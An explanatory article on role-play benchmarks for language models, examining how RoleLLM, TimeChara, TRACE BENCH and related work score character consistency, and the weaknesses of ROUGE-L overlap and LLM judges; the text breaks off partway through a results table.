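# Role-play and character-consistency benchmarks for language models: what they measure

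## What a role-play benchmark contains and how it is scored

Role-play benchmarks test how well a language model plays a character. The model being tested is called a *role-playing agent*, which is a language model instructed or trained to answer as a particular person, who may come from a novel, from history or from a user's imagination. A benchmark has several models play the same characters and scores their responses so that developers can compare the models. Most of these benchmarks date from 2023 or later, and their makers disagree on what it means to play a character well.

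People use such agents mainly for company and for stories. *Caught in a Mafia Romance* (2026), a study of Reddit posts and character descriptions from the chatbot service Character.AI, found that the two main uses were intimate role-play and fiction that the user and model make up together. Wang, Chen and Xiao (2026), in *Role-Playing Agents Driven by Large Language Models*, also list video-game characters and tutors as uses. In the survey *Large Language Models in the UK* (2026), 20.2% of respondents had used an AI companion, though nearly a third of those had only tried it once or twice. Aubakirova, Atallah and colleagues (2025), in *State of AI*, studied traffic on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to hundreds of models. Role-play, including adult content, made up about 52% of the text that open-weight models (ones anybody can download) handled there in mid-2025. That figure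 is based on automatic labels for a small sample of requests. Despite its large audience, Character.AI announced its bankruptcy in *An Update on Character.ai* (2026), and by December it had a buyer for its app, which had 21 million accounts, according to The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (2026).

### Four meanings of "staying in character"

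*TimeChara* (Ahn, Lee and colleagues, 2024) tests whether a model playing a character keeps to what that character knows at a given moment. In one question, the model plays Hermione Granger at Christmas in her first year at Hogwarts and has to say whether she saw Harry Potter get his Invisibility Cloak. Ron was in the room, but Hermione had gone home for the holidays, so the correct answer is no.

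Suppose the model, playing Hermione, answers, "Yes, and I told him he ought to look it up before he put it on." The *speaking style* is hers, brisk and a little bossy, and so is the *personality*, meaning the values and habits of mind she keeps from book to book, but the *knowledge* is wrong. Researchers call it character hallucination when a reply shows knowledge the character could not have or contradicts her history. "Negative, I have no record of that event" gets the knowledge right but the style badly wrong. "No, and I don't care where he got it" sounds like a schoolchild and asserts nothing false, but it gets the personality wrong because Hermione would care.

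The last criterion is *behaviour that fits the moment*. This girl has just heard of a magical cloak for the first time, so she would want to know what it does and who sent it. If she answers that she was at home and then starts on the history of the goblin rebellions, she is not doing what the character would do, though every sentence may sound like her.

Some benchmarks score these qualities separately. *EvolvingWorld* (2026) has separate marks for keeping within the profile (including what the character can know), for speaking style and for behaviour that follows from the character's motives. Separate marks are useful because improving one quality can worsen another, which a single score for staying in character would hide. For example, when Ahn and colleagues made characters much better at admitting ignorance, the personality ratings fell slightly, because a character who only denies knowing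 something has little chance to show her personality.

### The parts of a benchmark

Benchmark designs vary a good deal. In *Towards a Design Guideline for RPA Evaluation*, Chen, Yao and colleagues (2025) reviewed 1,676 papers and identified six attributes of agents, seven of tasks and seven kinds of metric. Still, nearly every benchmark has characters, a profile for each, a prompt, another speaker, a reply, a scorer and a rule for averaging. A design decision about any of these can change the result.

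Famous characters are convenient to test, but the model has usually been trained on the books they appear in. Peng and Chen (2026), in *Rethinking Role-Playing Evaluation*, replaced the character's name in the prompt with a placeholder, collected replies from three models, and restored the name before scoring. On CharacterEval, a Chinese benchmark with scores from 1 to 5, GPT-4o's average for character consistency fell from 2.884 to 2.792. Gemini 2.0 Flash's fell by about 0.02, and Llama 3.1 405B's did not fall. On another benchmark, an LLM judge (a language model that scores other models' replies) more often preferred replies written when the prompt included the name. Peng and Chen conclude that earlier results depended partly on what the models had memorized about the characters. The evidence from CharacterEval is thin, since only GPT-4o's drop was statistically significant. However, the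 test hid only the name of the character being played, which can leave other clues to the character's identity. Peng and Chen's own example still names the character's friends, Ron and Hermione.

The *character profile* is the text that tells the model who it is playing, and small additions to it can affect scores. In the same study, Peng and Chen had each model fill in a personality questionnaire as the character, then added the resulting four-letter type and its definition to the prompt. GPT-4o's character consistency score rose from 2.801 to 2.975, while Llama's fell from 2.898 to 2.887, which put GPT-4o ahead.

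The prompt also contains text besides the profile. Ahn and colleagues include a warning that a character who was absent from an event probably does not know about it. Without that warning, the Hermione question would test whether the model thinks of this unaided. Other benchmarks supply prewritten opening lines for the conversation. Kuaishou GameMind Lab (2026) tried this with five models and 200 cases in *TRACE BENCH*, a benchmark that turns each profile into a checklist and ticks off the items during a conversation. For 28.6% of the items settled in the first round, the scorer relied at least partly on the opening lines, which the lab itself had written, so the lab dropped the opening.

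The character under test may answer a fixed list of questions or talk with a *simulated user*, a language model that plays the human side. In Shi, Lian and colleagues' *PersonaArena* (2026), one fixed model speaks for everyone except the character under test, so that all the tested models have the same conversation partner. The partner's questions can greatly affect the scores. *TRACE BENCH* tested 26 models, then tested them again on the same checklists after giving its simulated user better ways to provoke the failures seen in the first run. Character consistency fell for every model, by an average of 8.48 points out of 100. GLM-5 lost only 2.83 points and rose from joint eighth place to first, while one small Llama model lost 18.87.

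Replies also vary because models generate text with some randomness. Three runs of the same test gave the model Hermes-4-14B overall scores of 74.14, 75.74 and 76.80. If a benchmark used a single run, its published score could have been any of these. Scores also depend on the settings. *TRACE BENCH* caps the length of each reply and turns off the models' step-by-step thinking, so its scores apply to the models under those conditions.

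Scores depend heavily on what the judge is given to read. Ahn and colleagues found that LLM judges matched human labels much more closely when they had a note of what the character had or had not witnessed. *PersonaArena* uses three judge models and adds a fourth when the three disagree too much.

Finally, *TRACE BENCH* combines the scores into a weighted average of character consistency (45%), language quality (25%), reply length (15%), diversity (10%) and short-term memory (5%). Qwen3.5-27B ranks fourth of the 26 models on character consistency but twelfth overall. Reply length accounts for 2.6 of the 3.9 points between it and the overall leader, Gemma-4-31B. For someone who wants a model to play Hermione faithfully and doesn't mind how long its replies are, the character consistency score is more useful than the overall score.

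### Forms of scoring

The cheapest way to score a reply is *text overlap*. A program counts the words that the reply shares with a *reference answer*, a stored reply that the benchmark's makers consider good. RoleLLM, a 2023 benchmark, relied on this method. One common measure, Rouge-L, finds the longest sequence of words that occurs in both texts in the same order, with gaps allowed. Suppose the reference answer is "No, I wasn't there. I'd gone home for the holidays." The false reply "Yes, I was there. I'd stayed for the holidays" shares six words with it in order, while the good reply "I was with my parents all Christmas, so you had better ask Ron" shares only one.

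A *right-or-wrong label* records only whether the reply is correct, for example, whether Hermione is right about having been at an event. In *TimeChara*, the judge gives each reply a 0 or a 1. Multiple-choice questions do not need a judge. The method suits tests of knowledge but little else, because a question such as how bossy Hermione should sound has no correct answer.

Many role-play benchmarks use *pointwise rating*, in which a judge scores each reply on its own. *Do LLMs Understand Personality?* (2026) gives typical instructions: 1 for a reply that clearly does not fit the profile, 3 for a mixed or uncertain case, and 5 for a clear fit. Before scoring, the judge considers how the speaker approaches the task, treats the other person and words things. The weakness of this method is that two judges can mean different things by the same score.

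In *pairwise comparison*, the judge picks the better of two replies instead of rating each on a scale. A model's *win rate* is the share of comparisons it wins, usually against one fixed opponent, and is hard to interpret without knowing who that opponent was. Some judges favour whichever reply comes first, so Peng and Chen ran every comparison twice with the order swapped. A reply won only if the judge picked it both times, and a split decision counted as a tie.

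A *trained judge*, or reward model, is a model fine-tuned on human ratings of role-play. CharacterEval's trained judge produced the scores for GPT-4o and Llama above. In 2024 Ahn and colleagues considered such judges closer to human opinion than GPT-4, but noted that nobody knew whether they worked on characters outside their training data.

General-purpose LLM judges have replaced text-overlap metrics for much of the scoring because many different replies can be right, and a judge can accept one that matches no reference answer. For this to work, the judge must know the character or have a profile good enough to compensate. It must also distinguish between style, knowledge, personality and behaviour, but *TRACE BENCH* warns that fluency, length and theatricality easily blend with fidelity into one general impression. And it must not favour a reply for its position or its resemblance to the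 judge's own writing, two biases that researchers have tested for directly.

Role-play benchmarks depend unusually heavily on LLM judges. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks of all kinds from conferences up to 2024. For at least part of their scoring, 81.3% used exact matching with a known answer and 17.1% used LLM judges.

### Checking the score itself

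*Construct validity* is the degree to which a score measures the quality it is named after. If a "character consistency" score mostly rewards models for having seen the novels in training, or for writing at the preferred length, its construct validity is low, even if it is computed carefully. Only 53.4% of the benchmarks that Bean and colleagues reviewed came with any evidence of construct validity, and 16.0% used statistical tests or estimates of uncertainty to compare models. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) describes a check that psychologists devised in the 1950s. Tests of the same quality should agree with one another more than they agree with tests of something else. For example, two tests of what Hermione knows should rank models similarly. If a grammar test also produces that ranking, the knowledge tests may be measuring general ability.

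The usual evidence is *agreement with humans*, the share of cases in which the judge and a person give the same verdict. For *Persistent Personas?* (2025), one author rated 50 dialogue items on the same 5-point scale as the LLM judge. Their scores were identical in 64% of cases and within one point in 94%. The 94% is less impressive than it sounds, because a judge that gave every reply a 3 would be within one point of every 2, 3 and 4. In *TRACE BENCH*'s stricter comparison, the automatic verdict matched the majority of seven annotators on 558 of 600 checklist items, or 93%. But the 26 models satisfied about 85% of their items on average, so a judge that passed everything would have agreed with people roughly 85% of the time.

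Agreement on single replies and agreement on the order of models are separate matters. A judge that marks every reply one point too high never agrees exactly with anybody, and still puts the models in the right order. *Rank correlation* measures the order. The common version, Spearman's, runs from 1 (the same order) through 0 (no relation) to −1 (the reverse order). With *n* models and no ties, and with *d* as the difference between a model's two ranks, it is

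ρ = 1 − 6 Σd² / (n(n² − 1)).

Here are five models from *TRACE BENCH*, ranked among themselves by character consistency and by overall score.

| Model | Character consistency | Rank | Overall score | Rank | d | d² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-31B | 95.46 | 1 | 96.02 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-5.5 | 94.42 | 4 | 95.30 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Claude-Sonnet-4.6 | 94.68 | 2 | 94.72 | 3 | −1 | 1 |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 94.25 | 5 | 94.31 | 4 | 1 | 1 |
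| Qwen3.5-27B | 94.53 | 3 | 92.10 | 5 | −2 | 4 |

The squared differences add up to 10, so ρ = 1 − 60/120 = 0.5. This is modest, given that one score makes up 45% of the other. It is also fragile, because ρ would rise to 0.8 if GPT-5.5 and Qwen3.5-27B, which are 0.11 points apart on character consistency, swapped ranks on that measure.

The correlation depends even more on which models are included than on such near-ties. Over all 26 models in the table, the same calculation gives about 0.94, because the weak models score low on both measures and the strong ones score high. A benchmark can therefore correlate very highly with human rankings over a wide mix of models and still be a poor guide to which of the best five to use.

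## Comparing replies with reference answers: RoleLLM

Scoring by text overlap requires a reference answer for every question, and *RoleLLM* (Wang, Peng and colleagues, 2023) used language models to write most of them. Its dataset, RoleBench, has 168,093 samples in which 95 characters from English scripts and 5 from Chinese ones answer questions. The paper also introduced RoleGPT, which is GPT-4 prompted to play a character, and two small open models trained on RoleBench: RoleLLaMA for English and RoleGLM for Chinese. The results are hard to interpret because GPT-4 helped to choose the characters, described them, supplied most of the reference answers and then judged the replies.

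### Building RoleBench

The characters come from 916 English and 24 Chinese film and television scripts. For the English scripts, GPT-4 named the main characters and rated how distinctive their speech was. The team checked the top-rated ones and dropped any with fewer than 25 turns of dialogue. The team had told GPT-4 to count a catchphrase or a strange way of speaking as a plus, so RoleBench leans towards loud, quotable characters such as Jack Sparrow, Shrek and Sheldon Cooper. An English character's profile consists of dialogue from the script plus a description and catchphrases, which GPT-4 wrote and the team checked.

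Most of the samples (147,609) use general instructions, the kind people give any chatbot. Wang and colleagues took these instructions, 1,500 in English and 1,479 in Chinese, from existing datasets, and RoleGPT answered them in character. Its prompt contained the character's description and catchphrases, and five relevant exchanges from the script formatted as earlier turns of the conversation. RoleGPT wrote six replies for each pairing of character and instruction. Five became candidates for reference answers, and the sixth was used to compare RoleGPT with other models.

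In one item, a model playing Dr. Hannibal Lecter must give the length of a list containing an apple, a banana and a cherry. A reference answer begins, "Three, my dear. The list contains an apple, a banana and a cherry," and goes on to praise the selection. This tests whether the model can imitate Lecter's manner in a dull task, but not whether it can represent what he knows or values, and he might refuse to count fruit. In another item, Stifler, the lout from *American Pie*, has to give the boiling point of water. His reference answers include both the correct temperature and a refusal full of swearing, and either would be in character.

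The other 20,484 samples are role-specific. GPT-3.5 generated each one from a passage of script or the character's description, writing a question for the character, an answer, and a confidence rating with reasons. For example, Twilight Sparkle, a unicorn in *My Little Pony*, has to say how she reacted to getting six tickets to a gala. The team discarded the 30% of questions with the lowest ratings, then about two-thirds of the rest for being too similar to other questions. Only about 35% of the role-specific questions in RoleBench came from script passages. The rest came from the descriptions, so they depend on what the GPT models had learned about the character in training.

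Expert annotators reviewed 100 random samples from each part. All the answers addressed the instruction, 84% reflected the character's style and personality, and 77% embodied style, personality and knowledge "correctly and elegantly". The 100% is less impressive than it sounds, because the paper lists a wrong answer as addressing the instruction. Abraham Lincoln, told to reverse the order of the words in "Alice visited the museum", answers "The museum visited Alice." When the taxi driver Travis Bickle is asked to explain his obsession with a woman called Betsy, the reference answer talks about him in the third person, so a model that sensibly said "I" would match it less well.

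### ROUGE-L and the three scores

To compute ROUGE-L, let L be the number of words in the longest shared sequence, m the number in the reference answer and n the number in the reply. Recall, R = L/m, is the share of the reference answer that the reply reproduces. Precision, P = L/n, is the share of the reply that matches. The usual score combines the two:

ROUGE-L = 2PR / (P + R) = 2L / (m + n).

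Another of Lecter's reference answers is "Ah, the beauty of simplicity. There are three items in your list." It has 12 words. Here is how three replies compare with it.

| Reply | Words | Shared, in order | ROUGE-L |
|---|---|---|---|
| "There are three items in your list." | 7 | 7 | 14/19 = 0.74 |
| "There are four items in your list." | 7 | 6 | 12/19 = 0.63 |
| "Three, my dear …" (the whole reply) | 22 | 2 | 4/34 = 0.12 |

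The ordinary chatbot's flat answer scores 0.74, and a wrong answer scores 0.63. The "Three, my dear" reply scores only 0.12, although RoleGPT wrote it for the same item and the paper presents it as a good reply. Having several reference answers per question can help, since a reply may be closer to one of the others. In RoleBench, however, the same model wrote all the in-character reference answers, using the same kind of prompt.

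Wang and colleagues report three scores out of 100, which differ in the reference answer:

- CUS (for "customized") uses RoleGPT's in-character answer and is meant to measure speaking style.
- RAW uses the plain answer from the original dataset and is meant to measure accuracy.
- SPE uses GPT-3.5's answer to a role-specific question and is meant to measure knowledge of the character.

CUS and RAW conflict to some extent. The flourishes that make a reply sound like Lecter are missing from the plain answer, so they lower the RAW score.

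A different problem with SPE is that, for characters in the training data, it largely measures whether a model remembers the answer to a very similar question. Its test questions are near-repeats that the team removed from the training data. The team chose them because it reasoned, sensibly, that the remaining questions dealt with unrelated facts, so training on some of them could not prepare a model for the others.

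### Scores and win rates

In the English results below, models answer new questions as characters that RoleLLaMA was trained on. LLaMA is the base model for RoleLLaMA. Alpaca and Vicuna are LLaMA models trained to follow general instructions, while ChatPLUG and Character.AI are existing systems for conversation and role-play. The win rates are against RoleGPT. GPT-4 judged one set of comparisons, and three graduate students in language processing judged the other by the same method.

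| Model | CUS | RAW | SPE | Average | Win rate (GPT-4) | Win rate (students) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoleGPT | 57.6 | 53.2 | 32.3 | 47.7 | – | – |
| Character.AI | 41.9 | 45.7 | 30.3 | 39.3 | 31.4 | 30.2 |
| RoleLLaMA-7B | 32.9 | 37.6 | 38.1 | 36.2 | 55.8 | 52.0 |
| Alpaca | 24.2 | 35.3 | 27.0 | 28.8 | 16.0 | 20.0 |
| ChatPLUG | 24.0 | 34.7 | 25.8 | 28.2 | 3.8 | 16.4 |
| Vicuna | 21.0 | 25.5 | 29.1 | 25.2 | 32.0 | 23.4 |
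| LLaMA | 12.9 | 12.3 | 25.5 | 16.9 | – | – |

Training on RoleBench more than doubled LLaMA's average score, and a larger RoleLLaMA with 13 billion parameters reached 44.7. Training on unedited script dialogue cut the average to 8.1, which Wang and colleagues take as a sign that the scripts need cleaning first.

ROUGE-L and the judges disagree about the best models. RoleGPT's average is 11.5 points above RoleLLaMA's, yet both GPT-4 and the students preferred RoleLLaMA slightly more often than not. Character.AI beats RoleLLaMA on CUS and RAW but trails it by more than 20 points in both win rates. (The paper's text puts RoleLLaMA ahead of earlier role-play models on all three scores, which its own table contradicts.)

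The judging instructions may explain part of this. Their criteria are the most distinctive speaking style and the richest knowledge of the role, and they don't include correctness. In one of the paper's examples, Jack Sparrow is asked whether some weights are in order from heaviest to lightest. RoleGPT's reply is "Aye, that be a yes." RoleLLaMA's reply opens with a yes, rambles about the weights, switches to "nope" and ends with another "savvy?" Although it contradicts itself, RoleLLaMA's reply might well win on style alone.

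The Chinese results show a larger gap between GPT-4 and the students. ChatGLM2 is the model from which the team made RoleGLM.

| Model | CUS | RAW | SPE | Average | Win rate (GPT-4) | Win rate (students) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoleGLM | 50.5 | 52.6 | 34.1 | 45.7 | 36.4 | 52.4 |
| RoleGPT | 53.7 | 57.5 | 24.8 | 45.3 | – | – |
| ChatPLUG | 38.9 | 61.4 | 31.0 | 43.8 | 28.9 | 19.9 |
| Character.AI | 42.0 | 55.8 | 28.7 | 42.2 | 28.2 | 19.0 |
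| ChatGLM2 | 39.4 | 50.6 | 31.0 | 40.3 | 24.2 | 19.6 |

GPT-4 and the students largely agree on the order of the models. For the five English models with win rates, Spearman's correlation is 0.9, because only Vicuna and Character.AI swap places. But the students and GPT-4 disagree about whether RoleGLM matches RoleGPT. The students split almost evenly between the two, while GPT-4 chose RoleGPT nearly twice as often as RoleGLM.

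GPT-4 may have favoured its own writing, a bias called self-preference. The English results don't fit this explanation well, since GPT-4 preferred RoleLLaMA to RoleGPT a little more often than the students did. The samples also differed, as the students judged 500 questions in each language and GPT-4 judged up to 40 for each character, or about 200 in total for Chinese.

The team also trained a version of RoleLLaMA on 80 characters and tested it on 10 others. Its CUS was 41.3, far above Alpaca's 23.2, and it won 64.5% of comparisons with RoleGPT when GPT-4 judged and 56.1% when the students did. Its SPE was only 25.7, about the same as the 25.5 of LLaMA, which had no training in following instructions. This suggests that an SPE of about 25 means very little. The training in style seems to carry over to new characters while the facts do not, as one would expect, though ten characters is a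 small sample.

### Likeness to GPT

*The Oscars of AI Theater* (2024), a survey of the field, states the assumption behind this kind of scoring, which is that the reference answer represents what users expect to see. This would be a reasonable starting point if a novelist had written the reference answer. In RoleBench, GPT-4 wrote the reference answers, so the scoring amounts to assuming that users expect GPT-4's version of the character.

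The reference answers for CUS are replies by RoleGPT, so RoleGPT's own score of 57.6 measures how closely one batch of its replies resembles another. A model that played Lecter better than GPT-4 does would give different replies and would probably score lower. CUS can therefore show that a model is approaching RoleGPT's performance, but not that it has exceeded it.

RoleLLaMA has a related advantage because the team made its training data in the same way as the test. When trained only on the general part of RoleBench, it scored 35.7 on CUS and 21.4 on SPE. Adding the role-specific part raised SPE to 38.1 and lowered CUS to 32.9. Wang and colleagues conclude that the role-specific data taught the model about its characters. It surely did to some extent, but it also taught the model how GPT-3.5 phrases such answers.

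Phrasing seems to affect SPE. LLaMA's score fell from 25.5 before any training to 21.4 after training on the general part, though learning to imitate characters' speech is unlikely to have reduced its knowledge of them. Wang and colleagues note that the role-specific answers have a less distinct style than RoleGPT's, so a reply with a strong voice would share fewer words with those answers. This could also explain why RoleGPT has the lowest SPE in the Chinese table, below the much smaller ChatGLM2.

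*Role-playing Prompt Framework* (2024) has the same circularity, since it generated its own questions and used GPT-4o's answers as the reference. Models scored higher on ROUGE-L after fine-tuning on the framework's data, and the paper treats this as better role-play.

The best defence of RoleLLM is its human comparison. The students preferred RoleLLaMA and RoleGLM to RoleGPT about half the time, and preferred the other models to RoleGPT much less often. Overlap with GPT's wording alone would be hard to accept as an explanation. Training on GPT-written data evidently gave these models something that people recognized as character. But the comparison is not fully independent of the reference answers, because judges had instructions to treat a reference answer, where the question included one, as the standard for knowledge of the role. It also supports the training method much more than it supports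 ROUGE-L, on which Character.AI ranked above RoleLLaMA.

### Testing ROUGE-L directly

A role-play score should go up when a model is told which character to play. In *Learning a Single Token to Replace Long System Prompts in LLMs*, Dong, Jia and colleagues (2025) tested this on RoleBench's English characters. Four models answered the questions with and without the prompt describing the character. GPT-4o then compared each reply with the stored GPT-4 answer, and the win rates come from its verdicts.

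| Model | ROUGE-L without prompt | ROUGE-L with prompt | Win rate without prompt | Win rate with prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.106 | 0.139 | 17.7 | 47.6 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.133 | 0.135 | 41.8 | 65.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.142 | 0.128 | 60.4 | 69.3 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.124 | 0.110 | 38.8 | 94.5 |

ROUGE-L fell for the two strongest models with the prompt when they received the character's description. Dong and colleagues suggest that the measure may have been useful when models struggled to produce a relevant reply at all, which fits the clear gain for the smallest model. The 94.5% figure also casts doubt on the reference answers, which define a perfect ROUGE-L score. GPT-4o judged that a model with 4 billion parameters nearly always plays the character better than those answers do.

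The win rates also need some caution, because Llama-3.1-8B beat GPT-4's in-character answers 60.4% of the time without any description of the character. Some questions address the character by name, which would have given the model a clue, but GPT-4o was probably still rewarding general quality as well as role-play. A second judge, Qwen3-30B, also preferred the replies generated with the prompt for all four models, so the direction of the effect doesn't depend on GPT-4o alone.

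Another comparison raises similar doubts. In *Reasoning Does Not Necessarily Improve Role-Playing Ability*, Feng, Dou and Kong (2025) tested 24 models on six benchmarks, including RoleBench, which they scored with ROUGE. On RoleBench's English test of new instructions, the tiny Qwen2.5-0.5B scored 20.41 and GPT-4 Turbo scored 18.57. But GPT-4 Turbo led on RoleBench's other English test, 25.93 to 19.04, and was well ahead on CharacterEval, where a trained judge model gives the scores.

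Feng and colleagues also had models reason step by step before replying. They found this could make the language more formal and structured, which is bad for most characters. Yet Qwen2.5-7B's score on the same English test rose from 21.15 to 25.81. Perhaps the reasoning improved the content enough to compensate, but a higher overlap score isn't enough to establish that.

Outside role-play, *Comparative Study of Large Language Models on Chinese Film Script Continuation* (2026) had two models continue film scripts and compared their ROUGE-L scores with an LLM judge's quality ratings. The correlation was close to zero for both models, at 0.08 for GPT-5.2 and 0.03 for Qwen-Max. Qwen-Max scored slightly higher on ROUGE-L but much lower on quality, possibly because it borrowed more wording from the original.

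### One question at a time

The first limitation Wang and colleagues list is that RoleLLM works with single questions and answers. In the Lecter example, the test ends once the model has counted the fruit. The model never has to remember an earlier remark or keep up the character's manner when somebody argues with it. *RMTBench* (2025) criticizes role-play benchmarks in general for reducing conversation to isolated questions, without a coherent context or a user with a goal.

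*Evaluating LLM-Generated Versus Human-Authored Responses in Role-Play Dialogues* (2025) found that the perceived quality of human-written replies rose as a dialogue went on, while the trend for model-written replies was significantly worse. A test that stops after one reply would miss this difference, even with better reference answers.

### RoleBench in 2025 and 2026

Researchers still use RoleBench, partly because it is large and free. *Thinking in Character* (2025) trained models on 137,920 RoleBench samples and tested them on other benchmarks. Using separate benchmarks avoids testing a model on answers from the same source as its training data, though the model still learns GPT's version of each character. *HyCoRA* (2025) instead used RoleBench to evaluate a new training method.

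*Persona-Pruner* (2026) changed the test to cover arbitrary characters rather than what a model remembers about famous ones. It replaced the characters' names with fuller descriptions and put the same 20 questions to all of them, so differences between the replies have to come from the character. This suits RoleBench, whose strength is style.

A more doubtful use of ROUGE scores on RoleBench is to check whether other training has harmed ordinary role-play. In *RoleCDE*, Lai, Song and colleagues (2026) used them this way after training models to follow a character's values in moral dilemmas, where models tend to choose the ethical option even if the character would not. After one kind of fine-tuning, Qwen2.5-7B's ROUGE-L fell from 0.238 to 0.210 on one part of RoleBench and from 0.238 to 0.234 on the other. Lai and colleagues consider such changes minor. They may be right, but a stable score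 is weak evidence that role-play is intact, because ROUGE-L rose by only about 0.014 when Dong and colleagues removed Qwen3-4B's character description altogether.

*The Oscars of AI Theater* recommends another way to use a reference answer. The method takes a good and a bad reply to the same prompt and measures how much more probability the model assigns to the good one. The model doesn't write a reply, so it isn't penalized for wording a good one differently. However, the method requires access to the model's probabilities, and someone still has to decide which reply is good.

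LLM judges can also score replies without reference answers or use those answers as evidence. *RoleMRC* (2025) adds a judge that checks replies against rules without a reference answer, so that errors in the stored answers cannot affect the verdict. *From Memory to Behavior* (2026), a study of imitating social media influencers, gives the judge a reference answer alongside the reply. The judge's scores correlate with human ratings at 0.561, so they account for about 31% of the variation in those ratings.

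## Testing what a character may know at a given moment: TimeChara

An LLM judge can assess a reply without a reference answer if it has the relevant facts. In *TimeChara*, Ahn and colleagues tell the judge what the character may know at a given moment in the story, and the judge decides whether the reply is consistent with that.

### Beethoven and Python

Shao, Li and colleagues (2023) introduced the term *character hallucination* in *Character-LLM*. They trained a separate copy of a small model, LLaMA 7B, for each of nine characters, including Beethoven and Hermione Granger. GPT-3.5 wrote the training text, which consisted of scenes from each character's life, using Wikipedia as its source.

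In the best-known example, an interviewer asked Beethoven how to write a sorting program in Python. Alpaca, playing Beethoven, answered with programming advice, as did a model trained to play him using only material about his life. ChatGPT, in the same role, denied knowing Python but then compared composing music to arranging the elements of a sorting algorithm. The remedy was to add "protective scenes" to the training data, fewer than 100 per character, in which someone keeps asking about things the character cannot know and the character is baffled. After training on these scenes, the model playing Beethoven replied that he didn't understand the question.

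This is an easy test for a strong model, which only has to know that Beethoven lived before computers. A question about something that will happen to the character next year is harder. The people and places in the question are all familiar, so the model has to work out when the event takes place.

Ahn and colleagues tested this with 15 questions about events late in the last Harry Potter book. They put the questions to models playing Harry and Hermione at the start of each of their seven school years. GPT-4 Turbo passed all 15 for the first three years and 14 for each of the next three, but only 7 for the last. GPT-3.5 went from 7 in the first year to 1 in the last. But distance in time may not fully explain these results, because in the main test GPT-4 Turbo passed only 19 of 50 Harry Potter questions about the future, some of which also concern events that are years away. The 15 questions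 may have been easier because a model can easily recognize the end of the series as the future.

### Five questions about one event

Ahn and colleagues define *point-in-time role-play* as playing a character as it is at one stated moment of its story. One reason for doing this is to avoid spoilers for people who haven't finished the books. TimeChara has 14 characters from *Harry Potter*, *The Lord of the Rings*, *Twilight* and *The Hunger Games*, and 219 combinations of character and moment. Because these series are so famous, leading models have good knowledge of their plots, and a wrong answer is less likely to come from a gap in that knowledge.

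The 10,895 questions are of five types, which the table illustrates with a single event. At the start of their second year, Harry and Ron cannot get through the barrier to the school train, so they fly to Hogwarts in an enchanted car.

| Type | Questions | Character and moment | Example | Correct reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Future | 2,923 | Harry, end of first year | How did he feel when he and Ron took the car? | He has no idea what this is about |
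| Past-absence | 1,886 | Hermione, Halloween of second year | How did she feel when they took the car? | She wasn't there |
| Past-presence | 3,459 | Ron, the same Halloween | How did he feel when they took the car? | He was there, and it was mad |
| Past-only, true premise | 1,379 | Harry, end of second year | Why did they take the car? | They couldn't get through the barrier |
| Past-only, false premise | 1,248 | Harry, end of second year | Why did they consider swimming to Hogwarts? | They didn't, they flew |

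"Past-only" is an unhelpful name for questions about what happened rather than whether the character was there. Only this type includes false premises, because a character cannot correct a mistake about a future it doesn't know, and cannot be present at or absent from an event that never took place.

### Making the questions and labels

Ahn and colleagues started with 1,037 Harry Potter scenes that other researchers had picked by hand, and used GPT-4 Turbo to extract about 300 scenes from each of the other series. GPT-4 then summarized each scene's event in one sentence and listed who was there.

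Some questions combine the event summary with one of 18 templates, such as "Were you present as …?" GPT-4 Turbo wrote the others without a template. To write a question with a false premise, it first changed one detail in the summary, such as the character, the object or the place, and then wrote a question about the altered event.

The third step was to choose a character and a moment. Every event and moment has a book and chapter number, so a program can check whether the event is in the character's future. If it is in the past, the list of participants shows whether the character was there. These facts determine the type of each question, so nobody has to judge it case by case.

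The type then becomes a *label*, a short text for the judge. First-year Harry's label states that he should not know about the flight or reveal it. Ron's label contains the scene and states that he should not claim to have been absent.

Finally, GPT-4 wrote a model answer for every question, and the authors checked the material by hand. They threw out 16% of the event summaries, 14% of the free-form questions with true premises and 22% of those with false ones. Crowd workers later reviewed 100 examples, two per example, and approved 89% of the questions and 92% of the participant lists, compared with 97% of the lists in the authors' own check. If a list left out a character who was present, that character's truthful "I was there" would count as a hallucination.

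The labels for absent characters are also too lenient. Hermione's label contains the whole scene and allows her to talk about it, provided that she remembers it correctly and doesn't claim to have been there. A Hermione who said she was already on the train, and then repeated what Harry hissed to Ron at the barrier, could pass. *TimeChara* tests whether she knows that she was absent, but not whether she knows only what others could have told her. The benchmark in *Staying In Character* (2026) distinguishes more finely what a character can know. Of its 4,386 multiple-choice questions from eight novels, 1,944 are about facts that the character has no access to at that point, and the correct choice is to refuse.

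### Judging with a label

The judge, GPT-4 Turbo, receives the question, the reply and the label. It identifies what the character may know, looks for evidence of knowledge in the reply, and returns 1 if the two are consistent or 0 otherwise. In a separate request, it rates from 1 to 7 how well the reply fits the character's personality, using a description of the character's traits from a fan site.

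To test whether the label helps, the team marked 300 of GPT-4 Turbo's replies by hand as consistent or inconsistent. GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 then judged the same replies with and without labels, and both agreed with the hand marking more often with labels. This is expected, because a judge without a label has to recall when events happened and can make the same mistakes as the model it is judging. Shao and colleagues had used GPT-3.5 without labels to rate hallucination from 1 to 7.

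An appendix compares the judge with two crowd workers, who each assessed GPT-4 Turbo's replies to 50 questions under four methods. The judge passed 33, 35, 42 and 42 of the 50 replies for the respective methods, and the workers passed an average of 31.5, 34.5, 40 and 40.5. The workers were slightly stricter but ranked the methods in nearly the same order, and they agreed with each other at least 94% of the time. However, the judge and the workers could still have disagreed about individual replies despite the similar totals, and there were only 12 or 13 questions of each type.

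Ahn and colleagues also used AlignScore, a small trained model that measures how consistent a reply is with the reference answer. They report that its results agree with the judge's. Both measures show that their own method helps, but AlignScore gives GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 Turbo nearly equal scores (24.1 and 24.6), while the judge's scores for the two are 18.5 points apart. AlignScore is therefore weak support for the judge's ranking of the models.

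### The results from 2024

The main results come from a sample of 600 questions because judging replies with GPT-4 was expensive. The sample has 200 future, 100 past-absence, 100 past-presence and 200 past-only questions. Except for the personality ratings, the results are percentages of replies that passed.

| Model and method | Future | Past-absence | Past-presence | Past-only | Overall | Personality (1–7) |
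|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 44.5 | 53.0 | 63.0 | 38.0 | 46.8 | 6.02 |
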